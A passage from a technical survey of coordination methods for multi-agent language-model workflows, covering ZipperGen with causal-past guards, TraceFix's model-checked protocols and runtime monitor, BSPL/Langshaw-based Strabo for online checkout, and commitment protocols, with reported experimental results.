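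A workflow can pass these checks and still leave out the supervisor, because the checks contain no company rules. The generated workflow runs in its own scope, so it can't read or change the surrounding workflow's variables, but the actions on the planner's list can still have effects outside the workflow. For refunds, it would be safer to keep payment off that list and put both approval and payment in the handwritten part.

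Bollig and colleagues tested planning by having each model distribute the expression (2 − 4) × (2 + 3) + 3/(3 − *x*) over three calculator agents. When *x* = 3, the last term divides by zero, and the instructions defined the result of the whole expression as 0. Each model ran five times with *x* = 2 and five times with *x* = 3. After a rejection, the model saw the error message and could try again, up to eight attempts in total.

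| Model | Accepted at first attempt | Accepted within 8 attempts | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| GPT-4o | 7 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| GPT-4.1 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

Every accepted workflow ran to completion. GPT-4.1 wrote valid workflows every time, but four of them returned −10 instead of 0 because they applied the rule about zero only to the division. Validation caught structural errors but did not detect that the model had misread the instruction. The models are old and the task is tiny, so the acceptance rates are weak evidence about current models. Newer models can also write a valid workflow for the wrong task.

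### Guards over the causal past

The owner of a branch decides using its own variables, which may be out of date. *Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows* (Bollig, 2026) gives the example of a code review team. A TestRunner tests a proposed change, a Security agent scans it, and a Committer decides whether to merge it. The Committer should merge only if both checks have passed for this version of the code and the Committer has received no later report of a problem.

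Causal Past Logic (CPL) lets a developer write such a condition directly into a branch or loop. A guard can use only events in the owner's causal past, that is, the owner's own earlier events and those connected to it by a chain of messages. The part of the Committer's guard that concerns the tests reads:

```
@TestRunner.candidate = candidate
and @TestRunner( (status ≠ failed and status ≠ pending)
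                 S  status = passed )
```

`@TestRunner.candidate` refers to the version under test at the latest TestRunner event in the Committer's causal past, so the first line rejects a pass for an older version. The operator `S`, read "since", requires that the status was "passed" at some point and has not been "failed" or "pending" since. The pass stays valid if the TestRunner goes on to additional checks, but lapses when a new test begins.

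Shekkizhar and colleagues saw agents act on expired approvals. A similar guard could require the supervisor's latest visible decision to be an approval for the same customer and amount. This would block an expired approval if the supervisor's program records the expiry and that record has reached the acting agent.

To evaluate guards, each agent keeps a vector clock, a list of how many of each agent's events lie in its own causal past. Each message carries the sender's clock, the truth values of the guard's parts and the variables that guards refer to. The receiver compares the two clocks entry by entry and copies the sender's newer information wherever the sender's count is higher. It then adds one to its own count.

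Suppose the TestRunner's sixth event is a message reporting a pass and its ninth is a message reporting a failure. When the pass report arrives first, the Committer's clock entry for the TestRunner becomes 6, and the guard uses the values from that event. If the failure report arrives before the pass report, the entry goes straight to 9. The pass report then can't overwrite the newer values when it arrives, because 6 is less than 9. A program that used the values from whichever message arrived last would merge the faulty code.

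If the failure report is still on its way, however, the guard is true and the Committer merges. A central monitor that logged messages when they were sent would have blocked the merge. Under CPL, an agent is responsible only for what it could have learned. That is fair to the agent, but a company may not find it sufficient. Where a mistake can't be undone, the developer could make the Committer request a fresh result and wait for it, which adds another exchange and more delay.

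Bollig proved that the value each agent computes for a guard matches the logic's definition, and checked this proof in Lean too. Because the guard selects the branch, a false value can keep the Committer out of the merge branch, whereas many monitors would only raise an alarm.

### Measured overhead and missing trials

The complete code-review guard, with four participants, took 0.05 to 0.07 milliseconds per event on a laptop processor and added 1.2 kilobytes to each message. In a series of artificial guards, the added data grew from 1.1 to 17 kilobytes per message as the number of participants rose from 2 to 32. The heaviest guard needed about 3 milliseconds and 58 kilobytes. These times exclude encoding, sending and storing the data, but they are small compared with a model call that lasts seconds.

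Bollig also tested whether a recent model can write guards. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, working through Codex, attempted two tasks three times each from short descriptions. One task required a guard that reads a distant agent's coin toss, and the other required a guard with the "since" operator. All six final workflows gave the right results. In one run, the model first applied "since" to the wrong agent's history, and its own tests exposed the mistake. Neither task required a guard to match a result to the right version, as the code-review guard does.

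The only other published experiment is the arithmetic test. Neither ZipperGen paper compares ZipperGen with a system built in LangGraph or AutoGen on task success, cost or number of coordination failures, or measures what happens when a participant crashes. The proof makes it unnecessary to test whether well-typed workflows can deadlock through mismatched messages, but it can't show how often such deadlocks occur in existing frameworks or how many users would be willing to write a global workflow to avoid them. According to its project page, ZipperGen includes a viewer that draws the message sequence chart during a run, which could help developers find the participant that the others are waiting for.

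## TraceFix: model-checked coordination with a partial runtime monitor

ZipperGen rules out deadlocks by restricting how a developer can write a workflow. In TraceFix, a language model writes a separate program for each agent, and a checker searches those programs for deadlocks before any agent runs. Xia, Li and colleagues (2026) designed TraceFix for agents that share something only one of them can use at a time, such as a laboratory instrument or a build server. Coding agents can often avoid this problem by working on separate copies of the files, which isn't possible with a laboratory instrument.

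### Model checking and TLA+

A model checker explores every state a system can reach and looks for one that breaks a given rule. Suppose a developer agent locks the code repository and then the build server, while a test runner locks the build server and then the repository. Each agent releases both locks in one final step. The two programs together have 13 reachable states, including one in which the developer holds the repository, the runner holds the build server, and each waits for the other. A test in which one agent finishes before the other starts will never reach that state. A model checker finds it because it tries every interleaving of the agents' steps.

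TLA+ is a widely used language for describing such systems. A specification lists variables, their initial values, the steps that may change them, and the properties that every run should satisfy. *TLAPS-Bench* (Cheng, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports that engineers have used TLA+ for databases such as MongoDB and Azure Cosmos DB. TLC, its standard model checker, searches a finite version of the specification and, if it finds a violation, returns the steps that led to it. Developers can also write in PlusCal, which looks like pseudocode, and translate it into TLA+.

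### From a task description to a checked protocol

In TraceFix, Claude Opus 4.6 drafts a topology from a task description, declaring the agents, the shared resources and the message channels. A resource is either a lock, which only one agent can hold at a time, or a counter for a limited supply, such as eight biological samples. Each channel has a direction and a fixed list of message labels. A validator rejects topologies with structural errors, such as a channel to an agent that doesn't exist.

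The model then writes a PlusCal process for each agent, which specifies when the agent sends, receives, acquires and releases. Where an agent must use its judgement, for example to decide whether to accept a section or ask for a revision, the process contains an `either/or` and TLC follows both branches. The check therefore covers decisions that a particular model would almost never make.

TLC checks four main properties:

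- **Deadlock freedom:** the agents never reach a state where some have not finished and none can move.
- **Mutual exclusion:** two agents never hold the same lock.
- **No orphan locks:** no lock is still held at the end of the run.
- **Channel drainage:** no message is left unread once all agents have finished.

All four are safety properties. Xia and colleagues left out liveness because a reviewer may legitimately keep asking for revisions, and requiring every run to end would rule out that protocol.

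If TLC finds a violation, the model receives the failing interleaving and edits the PlusCal processes without changing the topology. This repeats until TLC finds no violations. TraceFix then copies each agent's process word for word into its system prompt, together with a list of the channels and locks the agent may use.

### A data analyst who leaves too early

One of the largest tasks is the production of a survey paper by seven agents, with six locks and 17 channels. Four researchers each write a section, a data analyst makes their figures, a reviewer judges the sections, and an editor assembles the paper. In simplified form, the first draft of the analyst's process was:

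```
repeat 4 times:
    receive data_ready from a researcher
    send figures_done
stop
```

This works if the reviewer accepts every section. TLC found a 97-step run in which the reviewer asks researcher D for a revision after the analyst has served all four researchers and stopped. Researcher D sends `data_ready` again and waits for `figures_done`, which never comes. The reviewer waits for D's new version, and the editor waits for the reviewer's approval of the last section.

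The model replaced the count with a record of which researchers had finished, so the analyst keeps answering requests until all four are done. The next check exposed a similar early exit by the reviewer, and the model repaired that too. TLC then explored 7.7 million states without finding a violation.

### What the monitor enforces

While the agents run, a monitor checks every coordination operation (send, receive, acquire or release). It rejects an operation if the topology doesn't declare the channel, lock or message label for that agent. For example, Researcher A can write only to the analyst and the reviewer, and can lock only section A and the database. Locks are blocking, so an agent that requests a lock held by another agent has to wait until the holder releases it.

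The monitor doesn't enforce the order of steps. If 𝓔(𝒯) is the set of operations that topology 𝒯 allows and τ is the trace, the monitor ensures only that

τ ∈ 𝓔(𝒯)*

The star means that the allowed operations can occur in any order and any number of times. Apart from which agent holds each lock, this monitor has a single protocol state. An analyst that stops after four requests, as in the faulty draft, would not trigger the monitor, because stopping is not an operation.

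This monitor would not stop an unapproved refund. The agent could send `pay` on a declared channel at any time. The monitor doesn't check calls to domain tools, so it wouldn't stop a payment made through one either. The verified order is specified only in the prompt, and *LLM-as-Code* (2026) points out that a prompt can't guarantee the agent will follow it.

### Drafting and repair on 48 tasks

Xia and colleagues built 48 tasks by making an easy, a medium and a hard version of each of 16 scenarios, including hospital consultations, drug discovery and software releases. Thirty of the first drafts (62.5%) passed TLC, including 14 of the 16 for easy tasks but only 4 of the 16 for hard ones. The remaining 18 drafts passed after one to four repairs, and 11 of them needed only one.

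Deadlocks caused 20 of the 29 repairs. In six cases, a central agent, like the data analyst, left before the others had finished retrying. In seven, an agent waited only for one message when a different one might arrive. All nine tasks with locks but no channels passed immediately, because the model used the standard remedy of making every agent take locks in the same order.

Drafting and repairing a protocol took about ten minutes and cost $4.33 on average. TLC took less than a minute to check each final protocol. A company that repeats the same procedure every day would recover this cost quickly, but for a single run, the protocol would usually cost more than the run itself, which averaged $0.19.

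### Four runtimes compared

The tasks ran in simulated environments under four runtimes. Monitored agents had the process in their prompt, and the topology monitor checked their calls to coordination tools. Prompt-only agents had the same tools and prompts derived from the protocol, but the monitor only checked that a requested tool existed. In the mediated runtime, a central program handled all locks and messages for the agents. Chat-only agents shared a chat room and had no locks, channels or protocol.

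Each task ran three times with zero, one and two injected faults, such as a failed compilation. With two models, GPT-5 mini and the weaker GPT-5 nano, this made 3,456 runs. The results for GPT-5 mini were:

| Measure | Monitored | Prompt-only | Mediated | Chat-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average share of objectives met | 89.4% | 86.2% | 78.4% | 75.0% |
| Runs that met all objectives | 81.5% | 69.7% | 44.7% | 29.3% |
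| Runs that ended in deadlock or livelock | 8.8% | 21.1% | 4.5% | 32.6% |
| Tool calls that hit a busy resource | 3.2% | 7.3% | 1.9% | 61.2% |

In a livelock, agents keep acting without making progress. The mediated runtime had the fewest stuck runs but finished fewer than half of its tasks, because the mediator could not adapt when a domain tool failed. A low deadlock rate therefore does not necessarily mean that agents are making progress.

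The dining philosophers problem gives a more extreme example. In it, neighbours at a round table share forks, and each needs two to eat. In *Reward and Behavioral Measures of LLM Coordination in Dining Philosophers*, Hasan and BusiReddyGari (2026) had five copies of a model play 30 games. Mistral-Small 24B deadlocked in only 17% of its games, but none of its philosophers ever ate. The stronger models' philosophers did eat, and their deadlock rates were 10% for Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.2, 30% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 53% for GPT-5.4.

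Injected faults lowered the monitored agents' average in TraceFix from 94.8% to 84.5%, and to 75.0% on hard tasks with two faults, but the ranking of the four runtimes stayed the same. With the weaker GPT-5 nano, the monitored and mediated runtimes lost about 15 points, while the other two lost 30 to 36. The monitor rejected 2,350 operations with this model, up from 1,354. Xia and colleagues describe the smaller loss as a benefit of the verified protocol, but prompt-only agents also read instructions derived from that protocol, so the comparison is better evidence for enforcement than for verification.

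A single agent that performed all the roles in sequence cost $0.10 per run, about half as much as the monitored team. It took three times as long, 304 seconds against 93, but had no other agents to deadlock with. Xia and colleagues report its time and cost but not how many objectives it met, so their results can't show when a team is the better choice.

### Verification, monitoring and clearer prompts

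Compared with the prompt-only runtime, adding the monitor cut deadlock or livelock from 21.1% to 8.8% and raised full completion by 12 points. This is a large effect for a monitor that does not check order. It rejected about three operations per run, and a message on the wrong channel or with the wrong label would probably have left its intended recipient waiting.

Xia and colleagues tested the effect of verification on 15 tasks. For each task, they ran a protocol version that had passed TLC and one that had failed it, both under the same monitored runtime. Deadlock or livelock occurred in 31.1% of runs with the failed versions and 14.1% with the verified ones, while average completion rose from 72.6% to 82.1%. With 135 runs on each side, a rough 95% interval for the drop in stuck runs is 7 to 27 percentage points. The true uncertainty is larger because runs of the same task tend to be similar.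 The tasks probably come from the 18 that needed repair, so the result should not be applied to tasks whose first draft was already sound.

The gap was smallest without faults and grew when faults were injected. Faults cause retries, and many of the defective drafts went wrong only when an agent had to retry. In one software task, the version that failed verification completed every objective without faults but only 70.8% of them with two, while the verified version completed them all. TLC had found a circular wait in the failed version, which reduced completion but did not end any of its nine runs in deadlock.

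The effects of verification and clearer prompts are hard to separate because verification works through the prompt. Repairs don't change the topology, so both versions ran under the same monitor rules, and the difference must come from the instructions the agents read. In the software task, the failed prompt included an instruction for a developer to hold the repository while requesting the build server, which the repaired prompt omitted.

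A person can sometimes write a better instruction without a model checker. In *DPBench*, Hasan and BusiReddyGari (2026) tested the dining philosophers problem with all agents acting at once, and five models deadlocked in 25% to 90% of games. The worst, Gemini 2.5 Flash, went from deadlocking in 90% of games to none of 20 when an added paragraph told even-numbered philosophers to take the right fork first and odd-numbered ones the left. Neighbours then reach for the same fork first, and the one who misses it holds no fork and can't block anyone else. Asking each agent to consider what the others would do reduced the rate to 5%. One round of messages before each move hardly helped (87%), but three rounds reduced the rate to 0%.

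These results concern locks, where the remedy is well known and TraceFix's first drafts needed no repair. Model checking is more useful where agents exchange messages and retry, because few people would foresee a 97-step failure. No experiment has yet compared TraceFix's prompts with equally detailed instructions written by a careful engineer without a model checker.

### The remaining deadlocks and a program counter

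Of the 432 monitored runs with GPT-5 mini, about 38 (8.8%) still ended in deadlock or livelock. Xia and colleagues attribute these failures to agents that departed from the verified order. For example, the verified protocol might require both the developer and the test runner to lock the repository before the build server. If the runner locks the build server first, the monitor accepts the request because both locks are on the runner's list, and the circular wait that TLC had ruled out becomes possible again.

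This explanation is plausible but may not cover every case. The measure includes livelock, which TLC does not rule out even for agents that follow the protocol exactly. The mediated runtime also got stuck in 4.5% of runs, although its agents could not break the coordination rules.

Replaying the logs could settle the question by showing how many stuck runs, and how many successful ones, left the verified order. Strelbytska, Mészáros and colleagues (2026) note in *TLA-Verus* that TLA+ by itself cannot detect when a program drifts from its specification. In *trace validation*, developers record a program's steps and use TLC to check whether the specification allows that sequence. Merz (2024) describes this method for Java programs in *Trace Validation for TLA+*, and *Monitoring and Verification of Multitenant Kubernetes Clusters using TLA+ Trace Checking* (2026) applies the idea to the audit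 logs of computer clusters. TraceFix already has a specification for every task, and its agents coordinate through tools that could log each operation.

To prevent such departures, Xia and colleagues propose giving the monitor a program counter for each agent, which records the agent's position in its verified process. At the runner's first position, the monitor would accept only a request for the repository lock. Once the runner holds that lock, the counter would advance and the monitor would accept a request for the build server. At an `either/or`, it would accept the first operation of either branch. No monitor would need a view of the whole system, because TLC has already checked every way the agents' processes can combine.

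Xia and colleagues have not built this version. Like any gate, it could not make an agent act, so an analyst that stopped responding would still leave the others waiting. It could also become as rigid as the mediator if a tool failed in a way the process didn't cover.

The closest evidence comes from single agents. Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026), in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, gave a model a ten-step project in which some steps depended on others, and varied how it learned which steps were done, blocked or cancelled. Given only the conversation, Qwen3-235B completed 38% of the projects without an error. An accurate checklist raised this to 55%, an explicit instruction on each turn to 84%, and a gate that also refused wrong steps to 98%. When the model reasoned before each turn, the four figures were 80%, 80%, 88% and 95%, so the gate added much less.

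Their gate failed when its record was wrong. Introducing six or seven errors into that record per project cut success from 98% to 6%. In another test, the agent had to recognise from free text when a task was due, and the gate refused about 22 choices per run, 17 of which were correct. A program counter in TraceFix would advance on structured operations, which are easier to record accurately. *StateM* (2026), a harness for single agents, uses a similar rule. If a requested transition fails its checks, the run stays in its current state, and the agent can see what is missing, fix it and try again.

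### What bounded checking leaves unproved

TLC can only search a finite number of states, so TraceFix limits each channel to three waiting messages by default. TLC reports a fourth waiting message as a violation, so a protocol that passes has no reachable state with more than three messages waiting in a channel. Xia and colleagues repeated the check on five tasks with limits of five and seven and found no new violations. If the limit does nothing except trigger this report, the four tasks that had passed with a limit of three could not have produced new violations at the higher limits.

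The fifth task, a factory with seven agents, timed out after five minutes at every limit, although the main results list it as verified in under a minute. The verified version was probably simpler. Five of the 29 repairs responded to checks that took too long, and some of these simplified how agents retry in the model but not in the simulation, so the agents could retry in ways that TLC never examined. In the paired comparison, verification had mixed effects on these tasks and clear benefits on those where TLC had found a deadlock.

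A proof could cover systems of any size, but proofs are still hard to produce. Cheng and colleagues asked AI agents to prove properties of real systems in TLA+, and the best, GPT-6.1 Sol, managed 31 of 70. Proofs that cover any number of agents matter less for TraceFix, because each task has a fixed team.

A more serious gap is that the four properties don't require the agents to do any work. A protocol in which every agent stops immediately has no deadlocks, no held locks and no unread messages. A developer could add a property for the task, such as "when the run ends, the editor has received every approved section". If a language model wrote that property, it might be true of any protocol and so test nothing. *TLA-Prover* (Spencer, Bisharat and colleagues, 2026) screens for this by changing a property slightly and checking whether TLC then finds a violation.

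A protocol can also satisfy the four properties and still let agents act on outdated information. Khan (2026), in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, describes a flight agent that reads a travel date of 14 June and starts drafting a booking. The user then changes the date to 21 June, but the agent books the flight for 14 June. A lock on the date prevents this only if the agent holds it from when it reads the date until it has made the booking. *CoAgent* (2026) warns that agents would then hold locks for minutes while a model generates text, so other agents would queue up and deadlocks would become routine. In Khan's tests, this kind of locking multiplied costs by up to 1.6 with GPT-4o and 2.3 with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Letting agents work without locks and checking for conflicts before they write increased costs by about 8% on one workload and by no measurable amount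 on the others.

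## Strabo: an online checkout specified by information dependencies

TraceFix and ZipperGen both start from the order in which agents act. An information protocol instead specifies who may supply each piece of information in the agents' messages and what a participant must know before acting, and otherwise leaves the order free. Strabo, published in June 2026, applies this idea to the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a Google-led standard that lets AI agents shop with online merchants. Amit Chopra, Samuel Christie and Munindar Singh developed Strabo and most of the tools it uses.

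### Information instead of order

*Toolsuite for Implementing Multiagent Systems Based on Communication Protocols* (Chopra, Christie and Singh, 2025) illustrates the idea with a sale. Once a buyer has requested an item, the buyer may pay and the seller may ship at any time, so either can go first, or the payment and the shipment can cross in transit. A protocol that fixed one order would forbid harmless runs.

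They argue that traditional protocol languages cannot capture this scenario, but a trace expression nearly can. The shuffle in `request:(pay:ε | ship:ε)` allows payment and shipping in either order. It does not cover a payment sent after the request but received before it, unless the designer models sending and receiving as separate events. In an information protocol, the seller can ship even then, because the payment message already contains the order number and the item.

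### Keys and parameters in BSPL

Singh introduced the Blindingly Simple Protocol Language (BSPL) in 2011. A BSPL protocol lists messages and marks each of their parameters, usually as `in` or `out`. The sender must already know the value of an `in` parameter. It supplies the value of an `out` parameter by sending the message. The refund procedure, without the identity check, could look like this:

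```
Refund {
  roles Agent, Supervisor, Payments
  parameters out id key, out amount, out outcome
  private decision, approval

  Agent -> Supervisor: Propose[out id key, out amount]
  Supervisor -> Agent: Approve[in id key, in amount, out decision, out approval]
  Supervisor -> Agent: Refuse[in id key, in amount, out decision, out outcome]
  Agent -> Payments:   Pay[in id key, in amount, in approval, out outcome]
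}
```

The key, `id`, identifies one refund, within which each parameter can receive only one value. The agent can't send `Pay` at the start because it doesn't know `approval`, which only the supervisor's `Approve` message supplies. The supervisor can't both approve and refuse, because both messages supply `decision`.

The same rules cover the amount. If the agent proposes 40 euros, `amount` stays at 40 for the rest of that refund, so a payment of 400 doesn't match. A second payment is also impossible, because the first has already supplied `outcome`. BSPL doesn't need the extra guard that the state machine for refunds needed to compare amounts. The agent could start another refund under a new key, but it would need a new approval.

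*An Evaluation of Communication Protocol Languages for Engineering Multiagent Systems* (2019) points out that projection, which failed for the payment service under session types, is trivial in BSPL. Each role needs only the messages it sends or receives. The payment service doesn't need to be told whether the supervisor refused, because it isn't waiting for any particular message.

### Local checks without ordered delivery

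Christie, Singh and Chopra (2023), in *Kiko*, present a Python tool that enforces these rules. Each agent has an adapter, a program between its decision logic and the network, which stores every message the agent has sent or received. For a given key, the adapter enables a message if three conditions hold:

1. The agent plays the role that sends the message.
2. The stored messages contain a value for every `in` parameter.
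3. They contain no value for any `out` parameter, or for any parameter marked `nil`, which stands for information the sender must not have.

The adapter presents each enabled message as a form with the `in` values already filled in. The agent's code fills in the `out` values, and the adapter checks the completed forms against one another before sending them. If the code completes both a purchase and a rejection for the same quote, the adapter sends neither.

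Christie and colleagues proved that agents built this way can reach only states that the protocol allows. Each check uses only the agent's own messages, so no central program has to put events in order. Messages can arrive in any order, and duplicates do no harm. The adapters can therefore use UDP, a basic internet service that guarantees neither delivery nor order. Mandrake, a related tool from the same group, uses this tolerance to let a seller resend its shipment notice as a daily reminder, up to five times, until the payment arrives.

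Local checking can miss an event that has already happened, because `nil` means only that the sender hasn't learned of it. Suppose a seller withdraws a quote while the buyer is accepting it. If the withdrawal reaches the buyer first, the adapter disables the purchase. If the withdrawal is still on its way, the purchase goes through, as it would with a guard in Causal Past Logic.

Enforcement also depends mostly on the sender's adapter. The receiver's adapter only checks whether a new message conflicts with those it has stored. In the refund protocol above, the payment service never receives the supervisor's message, so if an agent bypassed its own adapter and invented a value for `approval`, the service would accept it. Companies that don't trust each other's software would need another safeguard, such as having the supervisor sign the approval.

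### Langshaw's clauses

BSPL becomes unwieldy in larger protocols, especially when several roles could supply the same information. In Langshaw, a higher-level language, the developer specifies actions and who has authority over which data, and a compiler generates the BSPL messages. Singh, Christie and Chopra (2026), in *Langshaw*, a paper first published in 2024, define these clauses:

| Clause | What it specifies |
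|---|---|
| `who` | The roles |
| `what` | The keys, and the information that completes a run |
| `do` | The actions, each with its role and its attributes |
| `sayso` | Which role may set each attribute, with a ranking if several may |
| `nono` | Pairs of actions that exclude each other |
| `nogo` | Actions that block another action from then on, but not the reverse |

An action's name also serves as an attribute. If `Reject` lists `Quote` among its attributes, the buyer can't reject anything until the seller has sent a quote.

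The ranking settles conflicts between simultaneous actions. *Peach* (Chopra, Christie and Singh, 2026) gives the example of a purchase in which both parties may set the price but the seller ranks higher. The buyer tries to accept a price of 100 just as the seller quotes 90. The quote succeeds, the acceptance fails, and the buyer can then accept the price of 90.

A checker examines the protocol before anyone writes an agent. It reports a protocol as unsafe if two roles could perform actions that exclude each other, and as not live if some run cannot complete. Singh and colleagues removed the rule that a buyer can't both accept and reject a quote. This made the protocol unsafe, because a buyer who had accepted could reject the order just as the shipper delivered it. The liveness check took less than a second for each of 13 protocols and about a tenth of a second for one about refunds.

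### A race in the Universal Commerce Protocol

UCP defines requests and responses between a platform acting for the shopper and a business selling the goods. The platform can create, get, update, complete or cancel a checkout. *Strabo* (Christie, Singh and Chopra, 2026) gives an example in which the platform creates a checkout for two red T-shirts. The business returns an identifier, a total of $54 and a note that the buyer's email address is missing. The platform supplies the address in an update. Once the checkout's status is `ready_for_complete`, the platform sends the payment details.

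Christie and colleagues noticed that this procedure depends on an unstated assumption that the platform waits for each response before it sends another request about the same checkout. Suppose the shopper's agent sends an update that changes the order from two shirts to one, then immediately sends a request to complete the purchase. If the network delays the update and the merchant processes the completion first, the shopper buys two shirts.

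They found this race by analysing the specification and don't report reproducing it on a running server. A client that always waits avoids it. A language model that requests several tool calls at once might not wait, and Concordat disables parallel tool calls to prevent this kind of error.

### The checkout as a Langshaw protocol

Strabo's main model of the checkout is called SimpleUCP. With some attributes left out and the actions grouped by role, it reads:

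```
who    Platform, Business
what   cid key, Completed or Failed
do     Platform: Create(cid, line_items, buyer, ...)
       Platform: Complete(cid, Created, id, payment_data, ...)
       Platform: Cancel(cid, Created, id)
       Business: Created(cid, Create, id, totals, ...)
       Business: Failed(cid, Create, reason)
       Business: Completed(cid, Complete, order)
sayso  Platform: line_items, buyer, payment_data, ...
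       Business: id, totals, order, reason, ...
nono   Created Failed
       Completed Failed
```

The platform chooses the key `cid` when it creates the checkout, and the business later adds its own identifier, `id`. In UCP, a checkout has no identifier until the business responds. The `sayso` clause prevents the platform from setting the total and the business from changing the list of items.

The dependencies determine what each side may do next:

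| Actions so far | Platform may | Business may |
|---|---|---|
| None | Create | do nothing |
| Create | do nothing | answer Created or Failed |
| Create, Created | Complete or Cancel | do nothing |
| Create, Created, Complete | Cancel | answer Completed |
| Create, Created, Cancel | Complete | do nothing |

The last row shows that the protocol, though formal and precise, omits a rule the company needs. No clause prevents the platform from completing a checkout that it has already cancelled. Christie and colleagues point out that the platform can send both actions at once, and they leave the outcome to the server's settings or to the business. The `what` clause doesn't mention cancellation either, so a cancelled checkout never counts as complete.

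SimpleUCP avoids the race because it has no update action. All the shopper's information goes into `Create`, and none of it can change afterwards. If the shopper wants one shirt instead of two, the platform cancels the first checkout and creates another with a new `cid`. The platform can't complete the new checkout until the business has answered `Created` for that `cid`, so the payment always applies to a known list of items. The drawback is that an observer can't distinguish a revised order from one the shopper has abandoned.

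Christie and colleagues also wrote a longer specification that keeps every update. It adds a second key, `v`, for the version, so each update adds new values instead of overwriting the old ones. It also includes the missing rule that a cancellation blocks completion. However, Langshaw applies such a rule only to actions whose shared keys match, so a cancellation labelled version 3 would not block a completion labelled version 4. The version key also doesn't impose an order, so the developer has to choose sortable labels and make sure that the agent acts on the latest one.

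### Enabled actions and the proxy

The agents run on Peach, which does for Langshaw what Kiko does for BSPL. Its adapter computes the enabled actions from the protocol and the current state, and fills in every attribute value that is already known. The agent's code selects an action, adds the remaining values and submits the result. The adapter rejects an attempt that no longer fits the protocol. Like Concordat, Peach limits the agent's options and checks its choice, but it derives the options from information dependencies rather than named states.

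In Strabo, a synchronisation server holds the shared record of actions. It can process each attempt on arrival or collect attempts and settle them in batches. Chopra and colleagues note that an attempt always succeeds if the server processes it alone, so the ranking in a `sayso` clause matters only in batches or when agents ask one another for permission in a decentralised set-up. SimpleUCP needs no ranking because it has no attributes that both roles may set. The choice between processing on arrival and batching still matters if the platform completes and cancels a checkout at the same time. According to Christie and colleagues, the first action to arrive takes effect if the server processes attempts on arrival, whereas a server that works in batches may accept both and let the business decide which to honour.

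Google's sample merchant doesn't support Langshaw, so a proxy in front of it plays the business role. When the platform performs `Create`, the proxy sends the merchant an ordinary web request to create a checkout. It waits for the response and then sends an update with the delivery details and discount codes, which UCP doesn't accept in the first request. Because it waits, it can't trigger the race. The proxy then merges the two responses into a `Created` action. It also translates field names and removes `cid`, which the merchant wouldn't recognise.

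The merchant remains outside the protocol. Strabo controls what its own platform agent sends, but another program with access to the merchant's web address could still send an update and a completion in quick succession. The proxy also has to report the merchant's responses accurately. The printed code for `Create` has no branch that returns `Failed`, although Christie and colleagues explain that a developer can write one.

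### What the tests covered

A Peach agent completed checkouts with Google's reference server. This shows that the Langshaw model is close enough to UCP for the two to work together, at least when nothing goes wrong. Christie and colleagues describe the test as a demonstration of feasibility rather than a full check of conformance. The model covers only the checkout and leaves out the companies that hold payment credentials and process payments.

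The platform agent takes 97 lines of code, compared with 915 for Google's sample client. The proxy adds another 163 lines, and the agent relies on the Peach adapter to manage sessions and the order of steps.

No language model chose any of the actions. In the code that Christie and colleagues printed in an earlier version of the paper, one function submits a fixed sample order as soon as `Create` becomes available. Another submits fixed payment data as soon as `Complete` becomes available, without checking the total. The paper suggests that a language model could "in principle" choose the actions. It reports no response times, so the overhead of the adapter, the server and the proxy is unknown. It includes no test with delayed messages or with an agent that attempts a forbidden action.

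*Ahoy* (Joshi, Singh and Chopra, 2026), which uses BSPL and Kiko, did let a language model choose which message to send and fill in the missing values. The model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which is small and now older, received the user's goal, the protocol, the message history and the list of enabled messages. In one run, it bought a pen from the cheaper of two sellers in 20 seconds, with four model calls. In another, it played a buyer in one protocol and a merchant in a second at the same time, exchanging 20 messages in 70 seconds without mixing up their data. It also chose express delivery for a user in a hurry and standard delivery for one who wanted the cheapest option.

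No message in these runs broke the protocol, and the adapter never had to reject one. That fits Concordat's results, where the model almost always used the tools it was offered. But Joshi and colleagues tested only a few scenarios, all with cooperative users. They included no comparison agent and left baselines to future work, so a model with the same prompt and no adapter might have done equally well. The reported times don't separate the time taken by the adapter from the time taken by the model.

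### Flexibility and its price

Information protocols are most attractive when agents belong to different organisations and their procedures keep changing. In an example from *Kiko*, a seller may deliver once it knows `payment`, which at first comes from the buyer. If the designers later let a bank supply it, the seller's decision code stays the same, because delivery depends on the information, whichever message carries it. In a protocol that lists messages in order, the designers would have to fit the bank's messages into the sequence.

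This freedom requires an unfamiliar notation. Developers have to express every rule about order as a rule about information, even if no real information is involved. For example, the parameter `decision` in the refund protocol exists only to make approval and refusal mutually exclusive. SimpleUCP has to fill optional fields with empty values because Langshaw has no optional attributes. Developers used to state machines may find such rules harder to review, and none of these papers tests how easily people learn or check them.

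Fixed values also suit some tasks better than others. BSPL's rule works well for refunds, because the amount should not change after approval. But shoppers often revise their baskets, and handling those revisions in Langshaw requires either a new checkout or a version key. Because of keys, the protocol also treats each checkout separately and doesn't limit how many an agent may open, so an agent stuck in a loop could create one after another without breaking a rule.

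The synchronisation server weakens the argument that these protocols need no central sequencer. Peach has a prototype adapter for direct messages between agents, but Strabo doesn't use it, and Christie and colleagues list decentralised operation as future work. The server is a modest drawback if one company runs both the platform agent and the proxy. If two companies ran them, they would have to agree on who operates the server, and neither could proceed while it was down.

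Finally, the dependencies don't oblige anyone to act. After `Complete`, the business may answer `Completed`, but SimpleUCP doesn't record that the business owes the shopper an order. *Tosca* (2017) adds such obligations as a separate layer of commitments on top of BSPL.

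## Commitment protocols and the promises of language model agents

A commitment records what one party owes another, which SimpleUCP does not do. It has the form C(debtor, creditor, antecedent, consequent), which means the debtor owes the creditor the consequent if the antecedent holds. In C(merchant, customer, payment, shipment), the merchant promises to ship the goods if the customer pays.

### The life of a commitment

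Yolum and Singh (2002), in *Flexible Protocol Specification and Execution*, defined six operations on commitments: create, discharge, cancel, release, assign and delegate. Chopra and Singh (2015), in *Cupid*, presented a language that also covers deadlines, and therefore the expiry and violation of commitments.

| Step | Who or what causes it | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Create | the debtor | the commitment is in force |
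| Detach | the antecedent comes true | the debtor owes the consequent unconditionally |
| Discharge | the consequent comes true | the debtor has kept the promise |
| Cancel | the debtor | the commitment ends, usually with another one as compensation |
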